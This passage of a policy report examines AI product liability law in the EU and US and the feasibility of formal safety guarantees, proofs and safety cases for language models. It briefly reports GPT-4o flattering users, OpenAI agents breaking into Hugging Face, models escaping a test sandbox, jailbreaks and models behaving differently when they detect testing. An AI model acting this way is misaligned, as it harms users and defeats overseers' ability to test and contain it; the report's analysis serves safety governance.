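- the victim shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If a case remains excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely for the court to presume it. The recitals give machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof this difficult, and add that the victim does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

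Manufacturers keep several defences. They are not liable for a product they never marketed or put into service, which probably protects them for most models still under test, or for a defect that results from complying with a legal requirement. The "development risk" defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was within the manufacturer's control. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. OpenAI could hardly have used this defence for the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, since Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

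If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect full compensation from either. A third party's conduct does not reduce their liability, but the victim's own fault can. No contract or national cap may limit what they owe the victim. The victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

### How far EU countries have got

EU directives do not apply directly, so each country has to pass its own law. In August 2026 Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress, including Spain and Portugal. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung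 des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

Someone injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old national law, though courts there must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. The rules will also differ somewhat between countries that meet the deadline. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that are keeping the development risk defence, while Finland's draft leaves it out. Finland and Sweden also use less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" test. Reed Smith thinks this wording may conflict with the directive.

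Financial loss and harm done during testing remain largely outside the new rules. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new legislation. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models do not give victims a claim for damages. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed interest in liability legislation to the summer's incidents with AI agents.

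### California's AB 316 and the federal AI LEAD Act

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 and is much narrower than the directive. The law (*Civil Code section 1714.46*) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove negligence, a product defect or some other existing claim.

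Defendants can also dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame someone else. A developer that cannot argue "the model did it by itself" can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right. It mainly prevents a jury from assigning part of the blame to the AI, as many participants did in the study by Nguyen and colleagues.

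In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a broader federal bill, the *AI LEAD Act* (US Senate, 2025). It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken express warranties. Developers would also be strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. Unlike the EU directive, the bill covers financial and reputational injury, so someone in Moffatt's position could sue under it.

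A victim claiming careless design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed when the developer sold or distributed the product. The bill does not settle whether a weight update to a hosted model counts as a new distribution. If the update doesn't count, a developer could argue that the model was safe when the customer first got access. The EU directive explicitly addresses this problem.

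A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request, as long as the developer was part of the suit and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer might have to pay in its place.

The bill would give victims four years to sue and would cover harm that occurred before it passed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The firm thinks covering past harm raises questions of fairness and due process. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as sponsors in March 2026, but PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists no votes on the bill.

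### Two model bills and a proposed shield

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills for states to adopt. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also treat a model's outputs as part of the product, which avoids the dispute about information that the EU directive leaves open.

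A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning and prompt-writing would not count as such alterations. When deciding whether a model was defective, courts would consider the quality of the developer's tests and whether it had retested the model after fine-tuning or a change in how the model was deployed. The developer would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If it could not produce them, the court could infer that they would have hurt its case.

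The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes without proof of any defect. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries caused by one developer's models over twelve months would count together, so a widespread fault in a chatbot could qualify even if each death happened separately. Deployers would be exempt. A developer that published its weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after publication.

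Both bills set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but neither has the gap that Kaplan's disclosure exposed in SB 53. The product liability bill also covers anyone who develops or controls a sufficiently capable model, regardless of its training compute. Under the ARCH Act, a developer that has passed the threshold once is also liable for its smaller models if they are capable enough.

California's SB 813 originally took the opposite approach. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the bill would have given civil immunity for harm caused by models and applications that approved private organisations had certified. The law firm Pillsbury explains that a certificate would have been a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. That wording might have protected even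 a reckless developer.

The California Legislature later reworked the bill. Its analysis describes a state commission that designates independent verification organisations, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026. The comparison below uses the liability shield as first proposed.

### One injury under six sets of rules

Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot runs on a model hosted by Larch, the invented developer. On 1 March 2027 Larch updates the weights, and the model stops refusing to recommend doses above the safe maximum. The pharmacy uses a model name that always points to the latest version, so it receives the update automatically and does not rerun its own dosing tests. A week later a customer takes an overdose through no fault of their own and loses $100,000 in medical bills and wages.

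| Rules | Who pays the customer | Who can recover from whom | What a good change record alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Larch or the pharmacy, in full, without proof of carelessness | Whichever pays can claim from the other under national law | It dates the defect; if Larch withholds it, the court presumes a defect |
| California law with AB 316 | Larch, the pharmacy or both, if the customer proves negligence or another existing claim | Either can seek the other's share | It shows what Larch knew and whether the pharmacy had notice |
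| AI LEAD Act | Larch; the pharmacy only if Larch is insolvent or out of reach | The pharmacy can claim back what it pays in Larch's place | It shows that a safer design existed |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Larch or the pharmacy, if the model was defective and each company's conduct was a proximate cause | Either can claim a contribution based on its share in causing the harm | If it is missing, the court can infer the worst |
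| ARCH Act | Nobody, because one injury is not a catastrophe | No claim arises | It could link this injury to others from the same update |
| SB 813 as first proposed | Possibly only the pharmacy, if Larch's certificate covers the update | The pharmacy may be unable to recover from Larch | It shows whether the certifier approved these weights |

The pharmacy is liable in the EU because it offers the chatbot under its own name, which makes it a manufacturer. Larch is liable as the maker of a defective component. The customer does not need to prove that the pharmacy should have retested the model, though whether it should have may affect how the two companies divide the cost. If Larch is based outside the EU, the customer can also claim from its importer or authorised representative.

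Under the AI LEAD Act, the pharmacy would not be liable for failing to retest the model, because it neither modified the model nor deliberately misused it. The customer might still be able to sue the pharmacy for negligence under state law. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

Good records from Larch would help the customer most under the AI LEAD Act. The customer has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, and the best evidence is the version Larch was running on 28 February. If Larch recorded the old weights and tested both versions on the same questions about doses, its documents would show that the old model refused and the new one did not. Without those documents, an expert would have to argue about what Larch could have built.

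The record can also help the developer. If a court would normally assign 70% of the fault to Larch and 30% to the pharmacy, Larch's final share would be $70,000. Had Larch announced on 1 March that the model no longer reliably refused dangerous doses, the court might assign 60% to the pharmacy for ignoring a clear warning, which would reduce Larch's share to $40,000. But the same announcement would prove that Larch knew of the danger and released the update anyway, which could expose it to punitive damages in the United States. A developer that finds such a fault is therefore usually better off restoring the safeguard than announcing its loss.

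### Contracts and insurance

Larch's contract might require the pharmacy to indemnify it, in which case the pharmacy would pay the whole $100,000. The Future of Life Institute asserts in the findings of both model bills that frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to customers who have little ability to test the model. It gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

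The EU directive would not let such a contract affect the injured customer, but it largely leaves how the companies divide liability to national law. It expressly allows a manufacturer to waive its claims against a small software supplier, which protects a start-up whose component ends up in a large company's product. Germany and Slovakia left this rule out of their drafts, and the German government considers it unnecessary because contract law already allows such waivers.

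The AI LEAD Act would ban contract terms that waive a deployer's rights or "unreasonably" limit the developer's liability. Courts would have to decide whether an indemnity counts as such a term. Both model bills are stricter, because they would void any promise by a deployer to indemnify a frontier developer. They would still allow the developer to indemnify the deployer, which makes sense when only the developer can see the training data and the full test results.

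None of this helps if the company that ultimately owes the money cannot pay, and neither the directive nor the two model bills requires insurance. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover software faults, lost data and psychological injury. The directive requires the Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance, but the first report is not due until December 2030. Until then, there may be little public evidence on whether AI developers can buy enough cover.

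Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million claim each year, and a careless one has a 3% chance. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, fair premiums would be $100,000 and $300,000. If the insurer can't tell the two apart and has equal numbers of each, it has to charge each developer $200,000, and the careful developer's extra testing doesn't lower its premium. Test results and change records would let the insurer charge them different premiums.

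### Does liability make developers more careful?

Supporters argue that developers will take more care if they have to pay for the harm they cause. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, Durbin predicts that lawsuits will "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". Unlike detailed regulation, liability does not require legislators to know which tests work, because the developer has a reason to find out. It also covers faults that no regulator has listed. For example, SB 53 would probably not have required a report on GPT-4o's flattery, but a person injured by the flattery could have sued.

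The incentive is weaker when the possible harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a $2 million test would remove a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10 million, so the test is worth its cost. But if the developer has only $100 million, including insurance, its own expected loss is at most $1 million, and skipping the test saves it money. Strict liability does not solve this problem, because it changes what the victim must prove without increasing what the company can pay. The ARCH Act is therefore weakest against the very large harms its supporters most want it to prevent, unless legislators combine it with compulsory insurance or a compensation fund.

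Lawsuits are also slow. The Raines sued in August 2025 and had no public trial date by December 2026. In that time OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The prospect of a lawsuit can still lead a developer to take care in advance, but courts will define reasonable testing for models that are no longer in use.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026), a Yale law professor who also co-wrote the 2024 article with van der Merwe, raises the more troubling objection that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Society depends heavily on the same companies to discover those risks, so liability alone is partly "perverse" as a way of governing frontier AI. In the *Raine* case, for example, the family is using OpenAI's published test of long conversations against the company, which would have no such result to explain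 if it had never run the test.

The newer rules reduce this problem without removing it. The EU's development risk defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. If a company refuses to hand over evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. However, a court can order a company to disclose only the evidence it has, which excludes results from tests that nobody ran. The Frontier AI Product Liability Act comes closer to solving the problem, because a court would consider the missing test itself when deciding whether the model was defective.

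Ramakrishnan would keep liability but prefers negligence to strict liability as the main rule, partly because negligence better accounts for benefits that the developer does not receive. A medical chatbot might prevent many more injuries than it causes, but the developer earns only subscription fees. If it had to pay for every injury, it might withdraw the product despite the net benefit. Negligence avoids this because the developer pays only for injuries caused by its failure to take reasonable care.

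But he would make negligence easier to prove. He thinks courts should let victims reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model behaves much as a human criminal would, or clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety. He would also allow more claims for financial and emotional harm in such cases. Even so, he considers it urgent that government bodies or neutral experts check how developers investigate risks before harm occurs. That seems sound for the largest harms, where damages are least likely to be paid in full.

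Stanciuc reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. His support is surprising because OpenAI would be a likely defendant. The framework's value would depend on its details, since it could expand victims' claims or cap them.

### Do safe harbours reward care or replace it?

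A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain standards. Supporters say this gives developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny they could otherwise refuse. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the original bill for offering a predictable framework without heavy regulation, but warned lawmakers to be careful about who does the certifying. A safe harbour could also answer part of Ramakrishnan's objection, because a certified developer would have less to fear from its own test results.

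But once a developer has its certificate, doing more than the certifier requires gives it little extra protection in court. If Larch found the dosing fault the day after certification, a full liability shield would let it save money by leaving the fault alone until the next review. The victim would bear the loss even though Larch knew of the danger. A certifier that depends on developers' fees may also hesitate to refuse a certificate, which is why SB 813 originally required certifiers to be independent of the industry.

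The other rules give less weight to compliance as a defence. Under the AI LEAD Act, breaking a safety regulation would make a product defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses, while following it would only be evidence in the developer's favour. Under the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, compliance alone would also not defeat a claim. The EU directive excuses a manufacturer for complying with a legal requirement only if the requirement itself caused the defect.

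A narrower safe harbour could keep more of the incentive by protecting a developer only for the exact weights, prompt and filters that the certifier examined. The protection could end as soon as the developer learned of a serious fault and failed to act. The developer would then need an accurate change record to prove that it still qualified. Larch would have lost its protection on 1 March, when it replaced the certified weights, and could have regained it only by having the new version tested.

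## Proof of safety before release: what can and cannot be guaranteed

Tests can miss faults, and paying damages cannot undo a catastrophe. A stricter rule would forbid releasing a model without a safety guarantee, which is a proof that the risk of a specified harm is below a stated limit.

### Why clean tests allow many failures

The most detailed argument for such guarantees is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), by 17 researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They note that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to meet strict safety standards. Some AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous, so the researchers want their developers to meet standards at least as strict. They compare AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and engineers needed better theory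 to bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

Simple arithmetic supports their doubts about testing. If a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean trials, at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A developer that runs 10,000 tests without a failure can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. Over a billion uses, that could still mean nearly 300,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the developer would need to run three billion tests without a failure.

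Even this bound holds only if the trials are independent and representative of real use. Attackers make them unrepresentative by searching for the rare prompts that work. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its public launch.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues write that such a car probably has a failure rate below one per million miles, but a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of covering the distance without a failure. The result also stops being valid if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

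Developers can get much better bounds on failure rates by combining independent safeguards. If a model and a separate filter each fail at most 0.03% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, both fail together at most 90 times in a billion uses. This bound does not hold if the same jailbreak can defeat both, because their failures are then related.

### World model, specification and verifier

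Dalrymple and colleagues call their alternative Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts, which a machine that makes DNA to order can illustrate. Suppose an AI system designs the sequences:

- The world model describes how DNA sequences relate to disease.
- The safety specification defines which sequences are unacceptable, such as any that could help someone to make a pathogen.
- The verifier checks each design and produces a proof, or a bound on the probability, that it meets the specification according to the world model.

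The machine makes only the designs that pass. Nobody has to understand how the AI system produced them.

Each part can be more or less rigorous, and the researchers grade them on separate scales.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the proof covers every possible world |
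| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: software that automatically searches for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proven bound, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Most current release tests belong at levels 1 to 4 of the verifier scale. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. At that level, the developer can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

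A safety guarantee is only as reliable as the world model it is based on. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.01%, this minimum is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. The researchers therefore suggest proving safety for short periods and renewing the proof. Monitoring software would compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system if they diverged.

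The approach also has practical advantages. Developers must state their assumptions, so regulators and the public can challenge them. Rival companies or countries could check a proof without trusting each other. Once someone has written a good specification, checking the next system against it should take less work.

### Can anyone specify harm or model the world?

Writing the specification may be the hardest part. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harmful" advice is difficult to define, since its effect depends on who receives it and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could specify something easier to measure, such as the absence of certain words, but a capable system may meet that specification and still cause harm. Misinformation is just as hard to define, because a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

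Critics also object that proofs are about symbols, while the harm happens in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the code was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land safely. Software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

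Living things are far harder to model than spacecraft. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell that had been engineered to be simple. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so nobody can prove by simulation that a new virus would be harmless.

Supporters reply that an inexact world model can be enough. For example, it can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself, and the proof is valid as long as the limit is correct. They also have narrower goals in mind, such as a DNA synthesis machine that provably won't make anything on a list of known pathogens. Proving this doesn't require simulating the human body.

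The second reply is convincing for known pathogens, but such a machine could still make a new pathogen that was not on the list. Each time the property is narrowed, it becomes easier to prove but provides less protection. Some critics complain that advocates cite simple, well-understood systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, and frontier AI to argue that they are necessary.

A correct proof must also describe the system that people use, and customers of a hosted model cannot check whether it does. A proof about one set of weights may not apply to the next, so each of GPT-4o's five updates would have needed a new proof.

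### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024, with Dalrymple as director, and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

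In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a phase that would have funded a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway.

The programme published its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), in May under a new director, Nora Ammann. She reported that the programme had moved £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA announces £22 million for eight projects on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to the code on Android devices.

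Neither reason for the change is an admission that guarantees for AI systems are infeasible. But the programme's first applications are now in ordinary software and hardware, where even critics accept that proofs work. HACMS, an American military research programme, provided good evidence of this when formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

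Verified software could still make AI safer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test through an unknown flaw in ordinary software. A provably secure sandbox would leave such models fewer ways to escape, though it would not make them behave better.

### What is impossible and what is only unavailable

Some guarantees are impossible in principle. Testing cannot prove that a failure rate is zero, however many tests are run, and any proof about the physical world depends on assumptions about that world. A standard language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so any particular harmful text is a possible output of the unfiltered model, and no valid proof can rule it out. The developer can still prove that the probability is tiny, or add a filter that blocks that exact text.

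Other impossibility results rule out less than they seem to. A classic theorem of computer science establishes that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, such as being secure. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is secure, especially if they designed it with the proof in mind. A model limited to 32-token replies has a finite number of possible replies, so a computer could in theory check every one. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁶⁰ of them, which is too many to check in practice.

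A more recent theorem concerns alignment, roughly whether a model would behave as its developer intends in all situations. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved that behaviour in tests cannot settle this question under three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions.
- The model can react to signs that it is in a test.
- At least two of the possible models behave identically in the tests and differently elsewhere.

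The argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption, since no test can distinguish two models that give the same results on it. Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with an agent that has to cross a field of lava. In all 1,000 test layouts the bridge has guardrails, but in real use only half the layouts have them. One agent always avoids the lava and another takes a dangerous shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing, but both pass every test.

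Tests are still useful despite the theorem, because tests drawn at random from real use would include layouts without guardrails and would soon expose the second agent. The theorem also covers only evidence from behaviour, so it does not rule out a proof based on the model's weights.

Santos-Grueiro also derived a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in real use can differ:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any behaviour. I measures how much the model can learn from its surroundings about whether it is in a test, from 0 (nothing) to about 0.69 (everything). If a developer disguises its tests well enough to bring I down to 0.005, no behaviour can be more than ten percentage points more common in real use than in tests. To limit V to one in a million, the value of I would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹³, which no developer could plausibly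 achieve or measure. Disguising tests therefore helps to find common faults but cannot rule out rare, catastrophic ones.

Many of the guarantees people want most are unavailable today, although no known theorem rules them out. These include a good specification of harmful advice, a reliable model of how viruses affect people, and a useful bound on a frontier model's behaviour in long conversations. The lack of an impossibility proof is weak evidence that anyone will achieve them soon.

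### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described formal verification as a heavy burden because it required highly specialised labour. They hoped AI would take over much of that work, and AI can now produce very long proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

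Nobody had to read all 17 million lines, because a program can check the proof. People mainly need to trust that program, which can be as short as a few hundred lines, and make sure that the theorem states what they meant.

Mathematicians agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long ago, but somebody would have to write the statement to prove about the pharmacy chatbot. "The chatbot never recommends more than the maximum dose" looks precise, but it would not cover two drugs that are safe separately and dangerous together, so a patient could still die even though the computer accepted the proof. Ammann expects this problem to grow as AI takes over the proving, because trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

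Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which turned out to be true, the claim that a large language model never gives dangerous advice is almost certainly false, so no improvement in proving ability will produce a valid proof of it. Automated proof should therefore help most with systems that engineers can design to be provable, such as a sandbox or a filter with simple rules.

### What researchers have proved about language models

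Since 2025, researchers have proved some narrower results about language models themselves. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt is acceptable. It treats the possible replies as a branching tree and always extends the most probable unfinished reply. Suppose that, when it stops, finished acceptable replies account for 70% of the probability, finished unacceptable ones for 5% and unfinished ones for 25%. The true probability of an acceptable reply is then between 70% and 95%.

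The researchers tested five models with published weights, ranging in size from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined a request with instructions designed to elicit bad answers. On the toxic language task, the program proved 142 prompts "safe" for the smallest model but only one for the largest, Llama 3.3. The program took about two minutes per prompt.

However, "safe" meant only that the model would give an acceptable reply at least 90% of the time. A prompt with that certificate could still produce 100 million bad replies in a billion uses. A developer could set a stricter threshold, but fewer prompts would pass.

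The method was better at proving that prompts were risky. On toxic language, it identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as random sampling did with the same amount of computing. It also showed that judging a model by its written reasoning can be misleading. In two reasoning models, 22% and 49% of the chains of reasoning that contained secure draft code led to a provably risky final answer.

The bounds apply only to the exact weights, prompt and sampling settings that the researchers checked, and to replies of at most 16 or 32 tokens, about a sentence or two. The number of possible replies grows exponentially with length. The method needs the model's full next-token probabilities, so a developer could run it on its own models, but outsiders cannot use it on models behind an API. A classifier or a set of fixed rules determines which replies count as acceptable, and either may be wrong.

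*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) gives a way to prove a minimum probability that a model will produce a harmful reply to a given prompt. The method uses the model's internal activity to steer a search towards harmful replies, then adds up the probabilities of those it finds. In one experiment with a single prompt on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies and could place the probability only between zero and about 5%. The search proved that it was at least 4 in 10 million, so a billion replies to that prompt would include at least about 400 harmful ones on average. The experiment used a crude test of harm, which counted any reply containing a term from a short list. Because the method proves only a minimum, it can show that a model is unsafe but cannot show that it is safe.

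Filters may look easier to certify than the models they protect. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, the largest with 8 billion weights. Each classifier turns a text into a long list of numbers, and its last layer converts the list into a score. The researchers drew a multidimensional box around the lists for 10,000 harmful texts and calculated the lowest total that the last layer could give to any point in the box:

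z = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper limits of the box in each dimension, wᵢ are the layer's weights and b is a constant. A higher total always gives a higher score. If even the lowest score is above the blocking threshold, the filter provably blocks everything in the box.

None of the three classifiers passed. The gaps were real, since some known harmful texts also scored far below the threshold, though some points in a box may not correspond to any real text. A looser statistical method certified that the classifiers would catch 55%, 80% and 90% of harmful texts, assuming that such texts follow a particular mathematical distribution. Lowering the threshold raised the weakest result from 55% to 100%, but about 37% of the texts that this classifier then flagged in a test were harmless. The proofs cover only the last layer and toxic language, so they would not support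 a claim about a biology or cybersecurity filter.

### Safety cases as a middle course

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable for a particular use. Its author divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, which may include proofs, tests and expert judgement. For AI, the main claim might be that a model is unable to cause a certain kind of harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper that reconsiders the foundations of safety cases, cites a template for such an "inability" argument about cyberattacks.

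The pharmacy could write a safety case for the claim that its chatbot will not tell customers to exceed a drug's maximum dose. Suppose that software reads every reply and blocks any dose above the limit in a table:

- A formal proof shows that the software blocks every excessive dose that it recognises.
- Ten thousand clean tests show that it fails to recognise at most 0.03% of doses, for example because the model wrote the number in words.
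- A pharmacist confirms each month that the table is correct.

If the chatbot mentions a million doses a year, the software could miss up to 300. If the model gets at most 1% of doses wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the software's failures, about three dangerous answers a year could reach customers. The pharmacy and its regulator can then discuss whether three is acceptable. The proof strongly supports one part of this argument, but the estimate of three also depends on the other two parts.

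Some frontier developers already write something similar. Anthropic's argument that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe has this structure, though with phrases such as "very unlikely" instead of numbers. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should justify accepting a model's risks and state what would undermine the justification. Dalrymple and colleagues also want safety cases, but with quantified guarantees.

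The main weakness is that the developer usually writes the case and chooses which claims to include. The pharmacy's case does not mention drugs that are dangerous together, and more evidence for its three claims would not reveal the omission. An independent reviewer has to look for missing claims as well as weak evidence.

### What proposed bans require

Some campaigners and legislators want to prohibit the most advanced AI, at least until it is safe. Their proposals do not require proof of safety, though they can sound as if they do. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

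Scientists could reach a consensus through tests, theory or both, so the first condition does not require a formal guarantee. The statement also does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree. The second condition lets the public block a system even if experts consider it safe.

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, lists no exception for a system that its developer has proved safe. The ban is based on what a system can do. It covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that someone could easily modify to do so, and AI capable of planning and carrying out the "disempowerment of humanity".

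Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the first category as systems that exceed human cognitive ability. The sponsors' wording also includes systems that only match it, and a court might apply that wording to models that already exist or soon will.

For other advanced AI, the bill would pause development until a new federal agency had written safety rules and set up a model review process. Developers would then need federal approval before deployment. The agency might ask for formal proofs, safety cases or ordinary tests, but this won't be known until it writes the rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

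A law that did require a strict guarantee would have to specify which property developers must prove. If it required proof that a general-purpose model could never contribute to serious harm, no developer could comply, and the law would amount to a ban. Some supporters of the bill would accept a ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who backs the bill in a personal capacity, thinks the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Someone who considers that risk much smaller would give more weight to the medical and scientific benefits lost to a ban.

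Legislators could require proofs only where engineers can realistically supply them. For example, a developer might have to prove that its test sandbox blocks every network connection outside an approved list, but submit a safety case instead of a proof for the model inside it.
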